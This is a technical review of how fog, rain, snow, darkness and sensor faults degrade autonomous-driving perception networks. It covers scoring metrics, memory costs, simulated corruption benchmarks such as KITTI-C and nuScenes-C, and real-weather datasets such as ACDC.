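# Robustness of driving perception networks in bad conditions, and its trade-off with memory use

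## How driving perception works, what degrades it, and where memory goes

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, LiDAR, which scans the surroundings with laser light. Most of the sensor data is interpreted by perception networks, which are neural networks that identify objects, surfaces or distances around the vehicle. The software that plans the route and applies the brakes depends on their output. Their accuracy drops in fog, snow and darkness, and when a sensor develops a fault, partly because the large driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes. Many of the known ways to recover some of the lost accuracy add something to the system, such as a second kind of sensor or a store of earlier frames, and these additions use memory in a computer that has little free. At the same time, engineers are shrinking perception networks to fit in the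 available memory. Whether these two efforts conflict is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without some background on the tasks, the sensors, the scores and how memory use is calculated.

### The tasks

Most robustness studies use object detection, in which a network takes a camera image and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. A few designs recur in the literature. The YOLO family predicts all its boxes in a single pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate regions and then classifies them, and DETR uses a transformer, an architecture that relates every part of the image to every other part.

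LiDAR data need different handling because a LiDAR produces a point cloud, which is a set of points in space, dense near the vehicle and sparse far away. The boxes predicted from it have a length, width, height and heading. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) work with the two main approaches in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*. The detector PointRCNN processes the points directly, thinning them out in stages and grouping each point it keeps with its neighbours. The detector SECOND sorts the points into small cubes called voxels and skips the empty ones.

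Bounding boxes don't suit the road surface, lane markings or free space. For these, engineers use semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel.

Planning a vehicle's path requires positions on the ground rather than in an image, so many recent systems compute a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of cells seen from above with the vehicle in the middle. The network extracts features from each camera image and uses the camera's known position to transfer them to the grid, where LiDAR and radar data can be added. These systems often store the grids from the last few moments, which helps them estimate speeds and keep track of a pedestrian who has just passed behind a van.

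### What the sensors measure, and what bad conditions do to them

A camera records light in colour and at high resolution but doesn't measure distance directly. A LiDAR sends out laser light, usually at a wavelength of 905 or 1550 nanometres, and in the most common design computes distance from the time the echo takes to return. Automotive radar sends out radio waves at about 77 gigahertz and measures both distance and speed directly from their echoes, but its resolution is low, so it separates and classifies objects poorly.

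Fog is the condition with the simplest physics. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset with three calibrated fog densities, use the standard formulas. For a camera, the light that arrives at a pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd),

where J is the light the object would send in clear air, A is the grey light of the fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Contrast thus decays exponentially with distance. For a LiDAR the light has to cross the fog twice, so the returning power falls by the factor exp(−2αR), where R is the range and α plays the part of β. In the densest FogDrive setting (0.06 per metre, a visibility of about 50 metres), an object 25 metres away keeps 22 percent of its contrast in the camera image, while its laser echo keeps 5 percent of its power. At 50 metres the figures are 5 percent and 0.25 percent. Droplets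 near the sensor also reflect laser light, and where their echo is stronger than that of the real object, the LiDAR reports a point in the fog instead. Some units can output the last echo in place of the strongest one, which recovers part of the scene.

Real measurements are broadly consistent with the formula. In their broad survey, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) describe fog-chamber tests at 17 metres' visibility in which LiDARs returned only a few points from a person 13 metres away. By the formula, about 1 percent of the echo's power survives at that distance.

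Fog barely weakens radar. Radar's wavelength is about 4 millimetres, fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 micrometres, and waves scatter very little from particles that much smaller than their wavelength. Raindrops are millimetres across, so radar's advantage shrinks in rain. Zhang and colleagues give an attenuation of about 10 decibels per kilometre for 77-gigahertz radar in heavy rain (25 millimetres per hour), against about 35 for a 905-nanometre LiDAR in comparably poor visibility. If these are one-way figures, an echo from 100 metres away keeps 63 percent of its power with radar and 20 percent with LiDAR. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found negligible effects of both fog and rain on radar, though "small" seems the safer word for heavy rain. In simulated bad weather, that paper and FogDrive both leave radar data clean, the former because nobody has validated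 a model of radar degradation. Some of the benefit of adding radar in these tests therefore comes from the decision not to degrade its data.

Rain does much of its damage on the sensor's surface. A single drop on a lens can blur or hide a large part of the image. Zhang and colleagues review measurements by Fersch and colleagues in which moderate rain in the air barely weakened a laser beam, while drops on the LiDAR's window reduced the signal by between a quarter and a half. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that LiDAR loses more signal and picks up more false points than radar does in the spray from other vehicles.

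Snowflakes are solid and large enough for a LiDAR to register them as objects. Snow whirled up by a leading car leaves holes in the point cloud ahead, in the area used for planning. Snow on the ground often hides lane markings from cameras long after the weather has cleared, and slush can freeze over the lens. Cold also affects some sensors. A temperature swing from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius can shift a LiDAR's timing by 6.8 nanoseconds, or about a metre of range.

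Darkness is mainly a camera problem, because LiDAR and radar emit their own signals. In low light, few photons reach each pixel, so random variation makes up a larger share of the camera's signal. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2020), Kamann and Rother simulated this in their test images by making dark pixels noisier than bright ones, which earlier noise models had not done. Glare from a low sun or a tunnel exit can saturate the camera sensor and wipe out whole regions of the image. Very strong light also blanks out an area around the source in LiDAR data.

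Dirt hits all three sensors. In one test an even layer of dust on the scanner's surface cut a LiDAR's maximum range by 75 percent, and deposits on a radar's cover weaken its signal too. Zhang and colleagues condensed such findings into ratings from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false or failed detection), of which these are a selection:

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (below 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
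| Heavy rain (above 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility below 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Snow | 2–3 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The ratings are judgements that summarise many different kinds of test, so a one-point difference between two cells means little. The ratings in the radar column are more reliable than the others.

Sensors also break or age independently of the weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults by origin: hardware (dead pixels, a fading laser diode), environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. Radar has characteristic faults, such as ghost objects from echoes that bounce off several surfaces. Safety engineers treat a broken camera under ISO 26262 and a working camera in fog under ISO 21448. Both alter the network's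 input, and both count as "corruption", which means any change to sensor data that no attacker intends. Possenti and colleagues point out that public datasets of adverse conditions concentrate on weather, so there is less evidence on ageing or misaligned sensors.

Corruption is distinct from two related problems, rare objects and deliberate attacks. A network may miss an overturned lorry even in a perfectly sharp image because its training data held nothing like it. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the change to the input that does the most harm to that particular network. Fog is not chosen to do harm, so the average result over many images is informative for corruption, but a defence against attacks has to hold in the worst case. Kamann and Rother left attacks out because they considered them mostly unrealistic. Researchers use "domain shift" for any difference between the data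 a network was trained on and the data it processes in use, whether the cause is fog, a foreign city or a new camera.

### How to score a network

A detection counts as correct when its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 0.33, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

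Average precision (AP) is then computed from all detections of one class, ranked by confidence. Further down the list, recall (the share of true objects found) rises and precision (the share of detections that are correct) tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so missed objects and false alarms both lower it. Its mean over classes is mAP, or mAP50 when the overlap threshold is 0.5. Segmentation uses mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies the same ratio to the pixels of each class and averages over classes, so a rare class such as "rider" counts as much as "road".

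For corrupted data the standard summary is the mean performance under corruption:

mPC = (1 / N_c) · Σ_c (1 / N_s) · Σ_s P(c, s),

where P(c, s) is the AP or mIoU on corruption type c at severity s, N_c is the number of types and N_s the number of severities. An mPC has meaning only for its own list of corruptions. Even the severities are a matter of choice: Kamann and Rother used five levels for most corruptions but averaged noise over the mildest three, because noise ruined the scores so thoroughly.

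Many papers instead report the share of its clean score that a network retains, which can reverse a ranking. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. Faster R-CNN's mAP50 fell from 0.56 to 0.45, while YOLO11m's fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Faster R-CNN looks more robust because it kept 80 percent of its score and YOLO11m kept 75 percent, but YOLO11m scored higher in both clear and bad conditions. The absolute score is more useful for choosing between finished networks because it measures how well each one detects objects in bad conditions. The retained share measures how much those conditions degrade a given design's performance.

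That share also depends on where the clean score comes from. Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from one dataset and their bad-weather images from another, and YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). Fog does not help detectors, so the two datasets must differ in something besides weather, and that difference also affects the retained shares.

Another convention compares a network with a reference network. Kamann and Rother define degradation as 1 − mIoU. Their corruption degradation is a network's total degradation over all severities of a corruption, divided by the reference network's total. The relative version first subtracts each network's degradation on clean images. The two measures gave different results among their older and independent segmentation networks. Those with better clean scores mostly did better than the reference on corrupted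 images but fell further from their own clean scores.

Confidence needs a score of its own, because a planner may brake for a detection at 0.9 and ignore one at 0.2. Confidence calibration is the agreement between the stated confidence and how often the network is right. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a sensor, and of calibrating the number ranges of a compressed network; both are unrelated.) The expected calibration error sorts detections into bins by confidence and computes

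ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of detections in bin m, N the number of all detections, and acc and conf the share of correct detections and the mean confidence in the bin. If a network makes 100 detections at a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, and another 100 at 0.4 of which 40 are correct, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

ECE is calculated only over the detections a network makes, so a network can have a low ECE and still miss many objects. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's mAP50 fell by 54 percent at night while its ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014. The confidence scores for the boxes it drew were still roughly accurate, but it missed many more objects.

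### Where the memory goes

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they make up nearly all of the model file. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights, which occupy about 100 megabytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) or 25 megabytes as 8-bit integers (INT8).

While the network runs, each layer also produces intermediate results, called feature maps, that the following layers need. For an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels, a layer with 256 channels (256 numbers per position) that works at a quarter of the resolution in each direction outputs 256 × 512 × 256, or 33.6 million, numbers. Stored in 16 bits each, they take about 67 megabytes. Switching from FP32 to INT8 weights saves 75 megabytes, only slightly more than this one map occupies. With six cameras processed in parallel, the same layer's output takes about 400 megabytes.

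Peak memory is the largest amount in use at any moment of inference, including both weights and intermediate results. Software can free a feature map once no later layer needs it, which keeps the peak well below the sum of all maps. Some designs must keep early maps longer. DeepLabv3+, the main segmentation network in Kamann and Rother's tests, uses them again at a much later stage. Stored past frames stay in memory even longer. A bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells with 256 channels takes 20 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and eight earlier grids take about 160, again more than all the weights. The size of the model file doesn't include feature maps or stored frames, so it is a poor guide to peak memory.

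Perception networks are limited by memory capacity and also by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor per second. A 67-megabyte map is too large for the small, fast memory on most chips, so the processor writes it to off-chip memory and reads it back, unless the software merges layers to avoid this. For six cameras at 30 frames per second, this moves 24 gigabytes per second for a single layer's output. Reading all 25 million FP32 weights once per frame takes 3 gigabytes per second.

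The makers' figures show how much room there is. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists two automotive computers, and a datasheet from NVIDIA gives a workstation graphics card for comparison:

| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | INT8 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE AGX Orin kit | 32 GB | up to 200 GB/s | up to 254 trillion |
| DRIVE AGX Thor kit | 64 GB | up to 273 GB/s | up to 1,000 trillion |
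| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q (workstation) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | – |

(NVIDIA gives Orin's bandwidth as 205 GB/s elsewhere.) From Orin to Thor, peak computing speed roughly quadrupled while bandwidth rose by a little over a third, so moving data is becoming the tighter constraint. The workstation card has more than six times Thor's bandwidth, so a network that runs comfortably in the laboratory may not do so in the car. These are also top-of-the-range developers' machines, and a production vehicle may have less. Perception also shares the memory with planning, recording and other onboard software.

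Model compression means reducing the memory or computation of a trained network. Pruning removes individual weights or whole channels. Quantization stores weights, and often feature maps, with fewer bits. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a larger one. Designers can also build a smaller network from the start, or give it less input. Han and colleagues narrowed the layers of PointRCNN to 70 percent of their original width, had it process fewer points and neighbours, and cut its peak allocated memory by 53.9 percent. Narrower layers alone would shrink each feature map by only 30 percent, so much of the saving probably came from processing fewer points, which does not change the size of the model file.

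## Tests with artificially corrupted sensor data

Researchers can't get fog and snow on demand, so most measurements of corruption robustness use clean recordings corrupted in software. Researchers take the labelled test set of a public dataset and apply a fixed list of corruptions, each at several severities, which gives one corrupted copy of the whole test set for each combination. They then run a network trained only on clean data, average its scores over all the copies to get the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and compare that with the clean score. Every copy shows the same streets and cars, so only the corruption can explain a difference in score. In comparisons between separate datasets, such as the one by Mahin and colleagues, differences between the scenes could also explain it.

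### Image benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a corrupted test set for image classification. It has 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and "digital" changes such as JPEG compression), each at five severities. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. They forbid training on any of the 15 and supply four other corruptions for tuning. The ban makes sense because Geirhos and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of distortion did not improve its performance on others. A high score after training on the test corruptions would therefore be weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen ones.

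The standard detector Faster R-CNN had almost the same average precision on clean COCO photographs and clean Cityscapes street scenes, 36.3 and 36.4 out of 100. On corrupted versions of the images, its score fell to 18.2 on COCO, half the clean score, and to 12.2 on Cityscapes, a third of the clean score. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects.

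The detector's backbone extracts features from the image, and its head turns the features into boxes. On COCO, a much larger backbone raised the clean score by 5.0 points and the corrupted score by 5.2. A more elaborate head on the small backbone raised the clean score by 4.1 points but the corrupted score by only 1.9. If the same holds for driving data, using extra memory for the backbone improves robustness more than using it for the head.

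Kamann and Rother extended the method to segmentation, with 19 corruptions and almost 400,000 corrupted images. They tested DeepLabv3+ with several backbones, from the large Xception-71 to MobileNet-V2, which needs about a tenth of the storage. These are some of their mIoU scores on Cityscapes, in percent. The middle column shows Xception-71 with one module replaced by a "dense prediction cell" (DPC).

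| Condition | Xception-71 | Xception-71 with DPC | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.8 | 72.0 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 76.9 | 70.5 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Gaussian noise (three mildest levels) | 14.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Realistic camera noise (three mildest levels) | 50.2 | 42.4 | 26.9 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 64.0 | 47.4 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

Blur did the least damage of the main groups. Xception-71 averaged 63 percent over the five kinds of blur, 38 over the four kinds of weather and 27 over the five kinds of noise, even though the noise average leaves out the two strongest levels. "Weather" is not a very useful category here, since fog lowered the score by 14 points and snow by 60. Kamann and Rother instead observe that corruptions that destroy fine texture (noise, snow, frost, JPEG compression) tend to do more harm than those that leave it partly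 intact. Their realistic camera noise also did much less harm than plain Gaussian noise. The two were not matched for severity, so the gap only hints that Gaussian noise exaggerates the harm from real camera noise.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kamann and Rother removed or exchanged one component at a time and retrained the network, more than 100 times in total. Atrous convolutions, filters that skip neighbouring pixels and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights, helped in most cases on Cityscapes. Without them, Xception-71 fell from 14.9 to 7.7 under Gaussian noise and lost 3 points under defocus blur. They argue that blur makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so a filter gathers more information by skipping some.

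The dense prediction cell is a module found by an automatic search that maximised accuracy on clean images. It raised the score on those images by 0.2 points but halved it under Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search overfitted to clean data. Engineers often use the same kind of search to find small networks, which may therefore have the same weakness.

DeepLabv3+ keeps early feature maps in memory and passes them to its final stages through a long-range link. With the ResNet-101 backbone, removing this link increased the degradation under realistic camera noise by 16 percent. With Xception-71, removing it raised the score by 2.3 points under defocus blur but lowered it by 3.5 points under brightness changes. Whether the link is worth the memory it uses therefore depends on the backbone. These findings apply only partly to other datasets. On PASCAL VOC, atrous convolutions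 did not help against blur, and on the large ADE20K dataset, the choice of components hardly mattered.

Size alone doesn't explain why some backbones are more robust than others. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, Xception-71 kept 60 percent of its clean score, the shallower Xception-41 kept 59 percent, ResNet-50 kept 53 percent, and MobileNet-V2 kept 49 percent.

### How the software makes fog and snow

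The simplest way to simulate fog in an image is to blend a haze over the whole picture. This method ignores distance, so a car 10 metres away fades as much as one 100 metres away. Foggy Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues used as a more realistic check, applies the camera formula from the previous section with fog densities β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At these densities, an object 50 metres away keeps 78, 61 and 37 percent of its contrast, respectively.

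For LiDAR the software has to decide whether each point survives, and where. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a set of LiDAR corruption benchmarks, adopt a physical model that compares two echoes for every point:

i_hard = i · exp(−2αR)

i_soft = i · (R² / β₀) · β_bs · i_tmp

Here i is the point's intensity in clear air. The first line applies the LiDAR formula from the previous section to the echo of the real object. The second line gives the strongest echo from the fog, where β_bs measures how much light the fog scatters back, β₀ is the reflectivity of the object, and i_tmp describes the fog's response along the beam. The factor R² cancels the ordinary loss with distance that i already contains. If the fog's echo is stronger, the software moves the point to a place in the fog. Otherwise the point stays where it is, with reduced intensity.

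When the fog's attenuation coefficient α is 0.02 per metre, the echo from a car 40 metres away has exp(−1.6), or 20 percent, of its clear-air strength. At 0.06 per metre it has 0.8 percent, and the fog's echo is then much more likely to be stronger than the car's.

The software models snow as individual flakes, scattered randomly around the scanner at a density set by the snowfall rate. It calculates how much of each laser beam every flake intercepts, allowing for flakes hidden behind others, and then changes the measurement much as it does for fog. *Robo3D* treats wet ground as a separate corruption. A film of water reflects part of the light away from the scanner, so the software deletes every road point whose echo falls below the sensor's noise level.

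### Benchmarks for 3D detection

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed list, with 27 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data at five severities. They include weather, sensor noise, distorted objects, misaligned cameras and LiDARs, and motion errors, such as failing to correct a LiDAR scan properly for the vehicle's movement during the scan. The paper applies the corruptions to three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of them because KITTI lacks the data for the others.

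The following mAP scores on nuScenes-C, out of 100, come from the strongest detector of each sensor type in their tests:

| Condition | Camera only (BEVFormer) | LiDAR only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise in camera | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
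| Gaussian noise in LiDAR | – | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Reduced LiDAR field of view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion correction | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Mean over applicable corruptions | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |

On average, the camera detector lost 45 percent of its clean-data score, the LiDAR detector 16 percent and the combined detector 11 percent. These averages cover different sets of corruptions, since LiDAR faults can't affect a camera-only detector, so it is safer to compare the detectors on one corruption at a time.

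The LiDAR-based detectors lost the most from faulty motion correction and the reduced field of view. Part of the second loss is expected, because the software keeps only 90 to 210 of the LiDAR's 360 degrees, or 42 percent on average. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a LiDAR detector that worked as well as before in the remaining sector would keep about 42 percent of its score. CenterPoint kept 35 percent. BEVFusion had not learned to work without full LiDAR data, so its cameras were of little use as a backup. It still had six intact camera images, yet it scored 27.2, far below the 41.7 that BEVFormer reached with clean cameras and no LiDAR.

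The KITTI-C results show the same weakness in bad weather. In fog, the LiDAR detector PV-RCNN fell from 84.4 to 79.5, while Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, fell from 85.9 to 44.6. When Gaussian noise affected only the LiDAR, Focals Conv did better, scoring 82.1 against 65.1 for PV-RCNN. Dong and colleagues conclude that fusion helps as long as one sensor stays clean but can do harm when the same event degrades both.

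Those KITTI-C figures are for cars. In the same fog, PV-RCNN's score fell from 54.5 to 0.7 for pedestrians and from 70.4 to 4.3 for cyclists. Ranking detectors by car scores alone would place PV-RCNN among the best in fog, even though it had almost stopped detecting people.

Dong and colleagues noticed that the two LiDAR detectors with the largest relative losses on KITTI-C, 3DSSD (24 percent) and PointPillars (16 percent), were both designed for efficiency. They suggest that efficiency may trade off against robustness. The evidence is weak, because the heavier Part-A² lost 15 percent, almost as much as PointPillars, so the case depends mostly on 3DSSD. That detector fell from 80.0 to 26.1 in simulated sunlight, which displaces at most 5 percent of the points. It processes only a sample of the point cloud, and stray points may have taken the place of useful ones in the sample.

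Kong and colleagues tested 34 LiDAR networks for detection and segmentation with eight corruptions at three severities. Networks with better clean scores often had better absolute scores on corrupted data, as in Dong and colleagues' tests. However, the share of the clean score that networks retained stayed flat or fell as clean scores rose. Some recent segmentation networks did worse on corrupted data than MinkUNet, the older network used as the reference.

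Kong and colleagues also found that networks that first flatten the point cloud into an image, which suits ordinary hardware well, were less robust than those that work on voxels. Detectors trained with 64-beam LiDARs suffered more from snow and motion blur than those trained with the sparser 32-beam LiDAR of nuScenes. They conjecture that sparse training data gives a network some tolerance of local noise but leaves it fragile when points are missing across the whole cloud.

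### Recent scores and what they measure

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores on Dong and colleagues' sets. Its detector, RoboDistill, combines LiDAR with the image encoder of SAM, a large segmentation network trained on 11 million images. On nuScenes-C it averages 66.2, against 62.3 for BEVFusion. (Both averages leave out faulty motion correction, because the paper lists identical values for that corruption under nuScenes-C and KITTI-C, and KITTI-C doesn't contain it.) Most of the gain comes from a few conditions, such as fog, where RoboDistill scores 68.0 against BEVFusion's 54.1, and a reduced LiDAR field of view, where it scores 47.3.

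On KITTI-C, RoboDistill scores 85.5 in snow and 86.8 in rain, compared with 34.8 and 41.3 for Focals Conv, the detector on which this version builds. But Song and colleagues had pretrained the image encoder on driving images with the same corruption types that the benchmark uses, at all five severities. With the original SAM encoder, the score in rain was 56.8, which is 30 points lower. The pretraining also accustomed the encoder to road scenes, which may account for part of that difference. Even so, the scores provide little evidence of how RoboDistill would cope with a corruption outside the list.

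The smallest version of RoboDistill, with 15 million parameters, averages 65.5 on nuScenes-C, only 0.7 points less than the largest, which has 100 million. This is encouraging, but the smallest version processes 5.8 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, which is still slow for a vehicle.

In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) followed the original rule of training only on clean data, using nuScenes. Their network separates the features that camera and LiDAR share from those that only one sensor supplies, so that a fault in one sensor affects the other's features less. They report higher accuracy than the recent networks they compared it with, on clean data and on every type of corruption. Their test set combines *Robo3D* with RoboBEV, a camera benchmark, and adds faults such as a LiDAR with a single working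 beam, so their scores are not directly comparable with RoboDistill's.

Scores on test sets with the same name aren't always comparable, because the sets can contain different corruptions. Kong and colleagues' KITTI-C and nuScenes-C have eight corruptions at three severities. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) uses a KITTI-C with 12 corruptions and a nuScenes-C with six. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies a third list of corruptions to nuScenes, for detectors that combine LiDAR and camera.

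### Severities, labels and missing snow

Each benchmark defines its own severity levels, so the same level can't be read as a standard measure of how bad the weather is. A shared scale is enough for comparing detectors, as *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) does at severity 3. In Dong and colleagues' sets, the most severe LiDAR rain is 7.29 millimetres per hour, far below the 25 that Zhang and colleagues count as heavy. The most severe motion fault, however, adds errors of about 0.1 to the entries of a rotation matrix. That corresponds to roughly 6 degrees, enough to shift a point 50 metres away by 5 metres, and a vehicle with working motion sensors is unlikely to err so badly. These choices partly explain the finding that motion faults do more damage than weather.

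The effect of the same corruption settings can also vary widely between datasets. With the same fog model and densities, PointPillars lost 12 percent of its score on nuScenes-C, 18 percent on KITTI-C and 98 percent on Waymo-C. The datasets differ in sensors, object classes and scoring rules, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

When camera and LiDAR data are corrupted together, the severity may also differ between the sensors. Dong and colleagues set the LiDAR fog by its attenuation coefficient, but for images they used a graphics library's preset strengths and a grey overlay. The two fog densities were not calibrated to each other, so a fusion network may receive thin fog from one sensor and thick fog from the other.

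The benchmark's simulated rain was checked against the real rainy scenes in nuScenes. Agreement was good for LiDAR, where CenterPoint scored 56.1 in simulated rain and 54.2 in real rain. The camera detector BEVFormer scored 25.0 in simulated rain but 44.0 in real rain, slightly more than in sunshine. The detectors ranked in broadly the same order in both, which supports using the benchmark to choose between them, but not using its camera scores to predict performance in real rain.

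The labels cause a subtler problem because they come from the clean recording. They contain none of the mistakes that annotators make in murky images, but they include objects that the corruption has erased completely. *Robo3D* deletes laser points from vehicles to imitate dark paint but keeps the vehicles' boxes in the labels. A car that no longer appears in the data therefore counts as a miss for every detector. This is right for safety, since the car would still be on the road, but it puts the highest achievable score below 100 by an unknown amount. A low score may therefore reflect the sensor more than the network.

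Simulated snow is also incomplete. The LiDAR models add falling flakes, and *Robo3D* can simulate a wet road, but neither *Robo3D* nor Dong and colleagues' datasets include snow-covered parked cars, buried kerbs or lanes narrowed by ploughed snow. A thick layer of snow changes both a car's shape and how strongly it reflects the laser. In one set of real recordings, LiDAR detection scores rose with snowfall, whereas these simulations predict that they would fall.

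## Tests on data recorded in real snow, rain, fog and darkness

Recordings made in bad weather include the snow-covered cars that simulations leave out, and changes in traffic, such as drivers keeping a longer distance on ice. They are harder to interpret, though, because nobody can film the same street with the same traffic both with and without fog, so the clear and foggy test sets always differ in more than the weather. They are also hard to label because people can hardly see what is in them.

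### The datasets and their labels

Four datasets supply most of the evidence. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides camera images for semantic segmentation. The dataset from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), also called DENSE, contains camera, LiDAR and radar data recorded together. The other two concentrate on snow: the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC), by Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), and the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), which Kurup and Bos introduced in *DSOR* (2021). WADS is the smallest of the four, with 1,828 scans according to *LiSnowNet* (2022).

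| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Switzerland | Camera | 4,006 images, about 1,000 each in fog, rain, snow and at night; a class for every pixel |
| Seeing Through Fog | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | Cameras, LiDAR, radar | About 13,500 frames, with some 2,000 in fog on the road and 1,500 in a fog chamber; boxes |
| CADC | Ontario, Canada | Cameras, LiDAR | 7,000 frames in winter weather; 3D boxes |
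| WADS | Michigan, USA | LiDAR, cameras | 1,828 scans in moderate to severe snow; a class for every laser point |

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route once in bad conditions and once on a clear day, and matched the images by GPS. An annotator first labelled the bad-weather image alone, leaving out every pixel whose class was in doubt. The annotator then used the clear image of the same place, and the video around the original image, to fill in or correct labels, such as marking snow-covered road as "road". The clear image only helps with things that stand still, so for a pedestrian in the dark the annotator depends on the video. Scoring ignores any pixels that remain unclear. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average.

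The pixels whose label changed between the two passes form a mask of regions that a person can't identify from the image alone. Sakaridis and colleagues used the mask to test whether networks lower their confidence in those regions. A pixel with confidence below a threshold raises the network's score if it is inside the mask and lowers it if it is outside, and the score is averaged over many thresholds. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with its own confidence values, which was lower than the 70.0 it scored with confidence fixed at 100 percent everywhere. With the mask itself as the confidence, it scored 73.3.

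Labels made without such help tend to make the network look more accurate than it is. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in fog and the detector misses the same pedestrian, its score does not drop. Simulated test sets have the opposite bias, since their labels include objects that the corruption has erased.

Recordings with very poor visibility are also rare. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe in winter and labelled every hundredth frame, but obtained only about 1,000 frames with visibility below 100 metres. They added recordings from a fog chamber, where they could set the visibility to 30, 40 or 50 metres.

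CADC lists the number of laser points inside each 3D box. The dataset has no labels for snowflakes, as *LIORNet* (2026) points out, so researchers have to estimate the snowfall with a filter. WADS labels both falling and accumulated snow, as separate classes.

### Camera networks trained on clear images

Sakaridis and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3+ on the clear daytime images of Cityscapes and tested it on the recordings in ACDC. Its mIoU was 50.0 percent in rain, 45.7 in fog, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. In Kamann and Rother's simulated weather, the best DeepLabv3+ backbone scored about 64 percent in fog but only 19 in snow. The backbones and scenes may differ, so the individual scores aren't comparable. But the gap between fog and snow was about 45 points in simulation and only 4 in the recordings, which suggests that the simulated snow was much too destructive relative to the simulated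 fog.

Training the same design on ACDC's own training images raised its score over all conditions from 41.6 to 70.0. Much of the loss therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from information missing in them. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to weather, because the network also adapted to Swiss streets and this particular camera.

Mahin and colleagues trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC. They scored the detectors on cars, buses, trucks and people.

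| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Mean mAP50 on ACDC | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.437 | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.501 | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.509 | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.450 | 0.804 |
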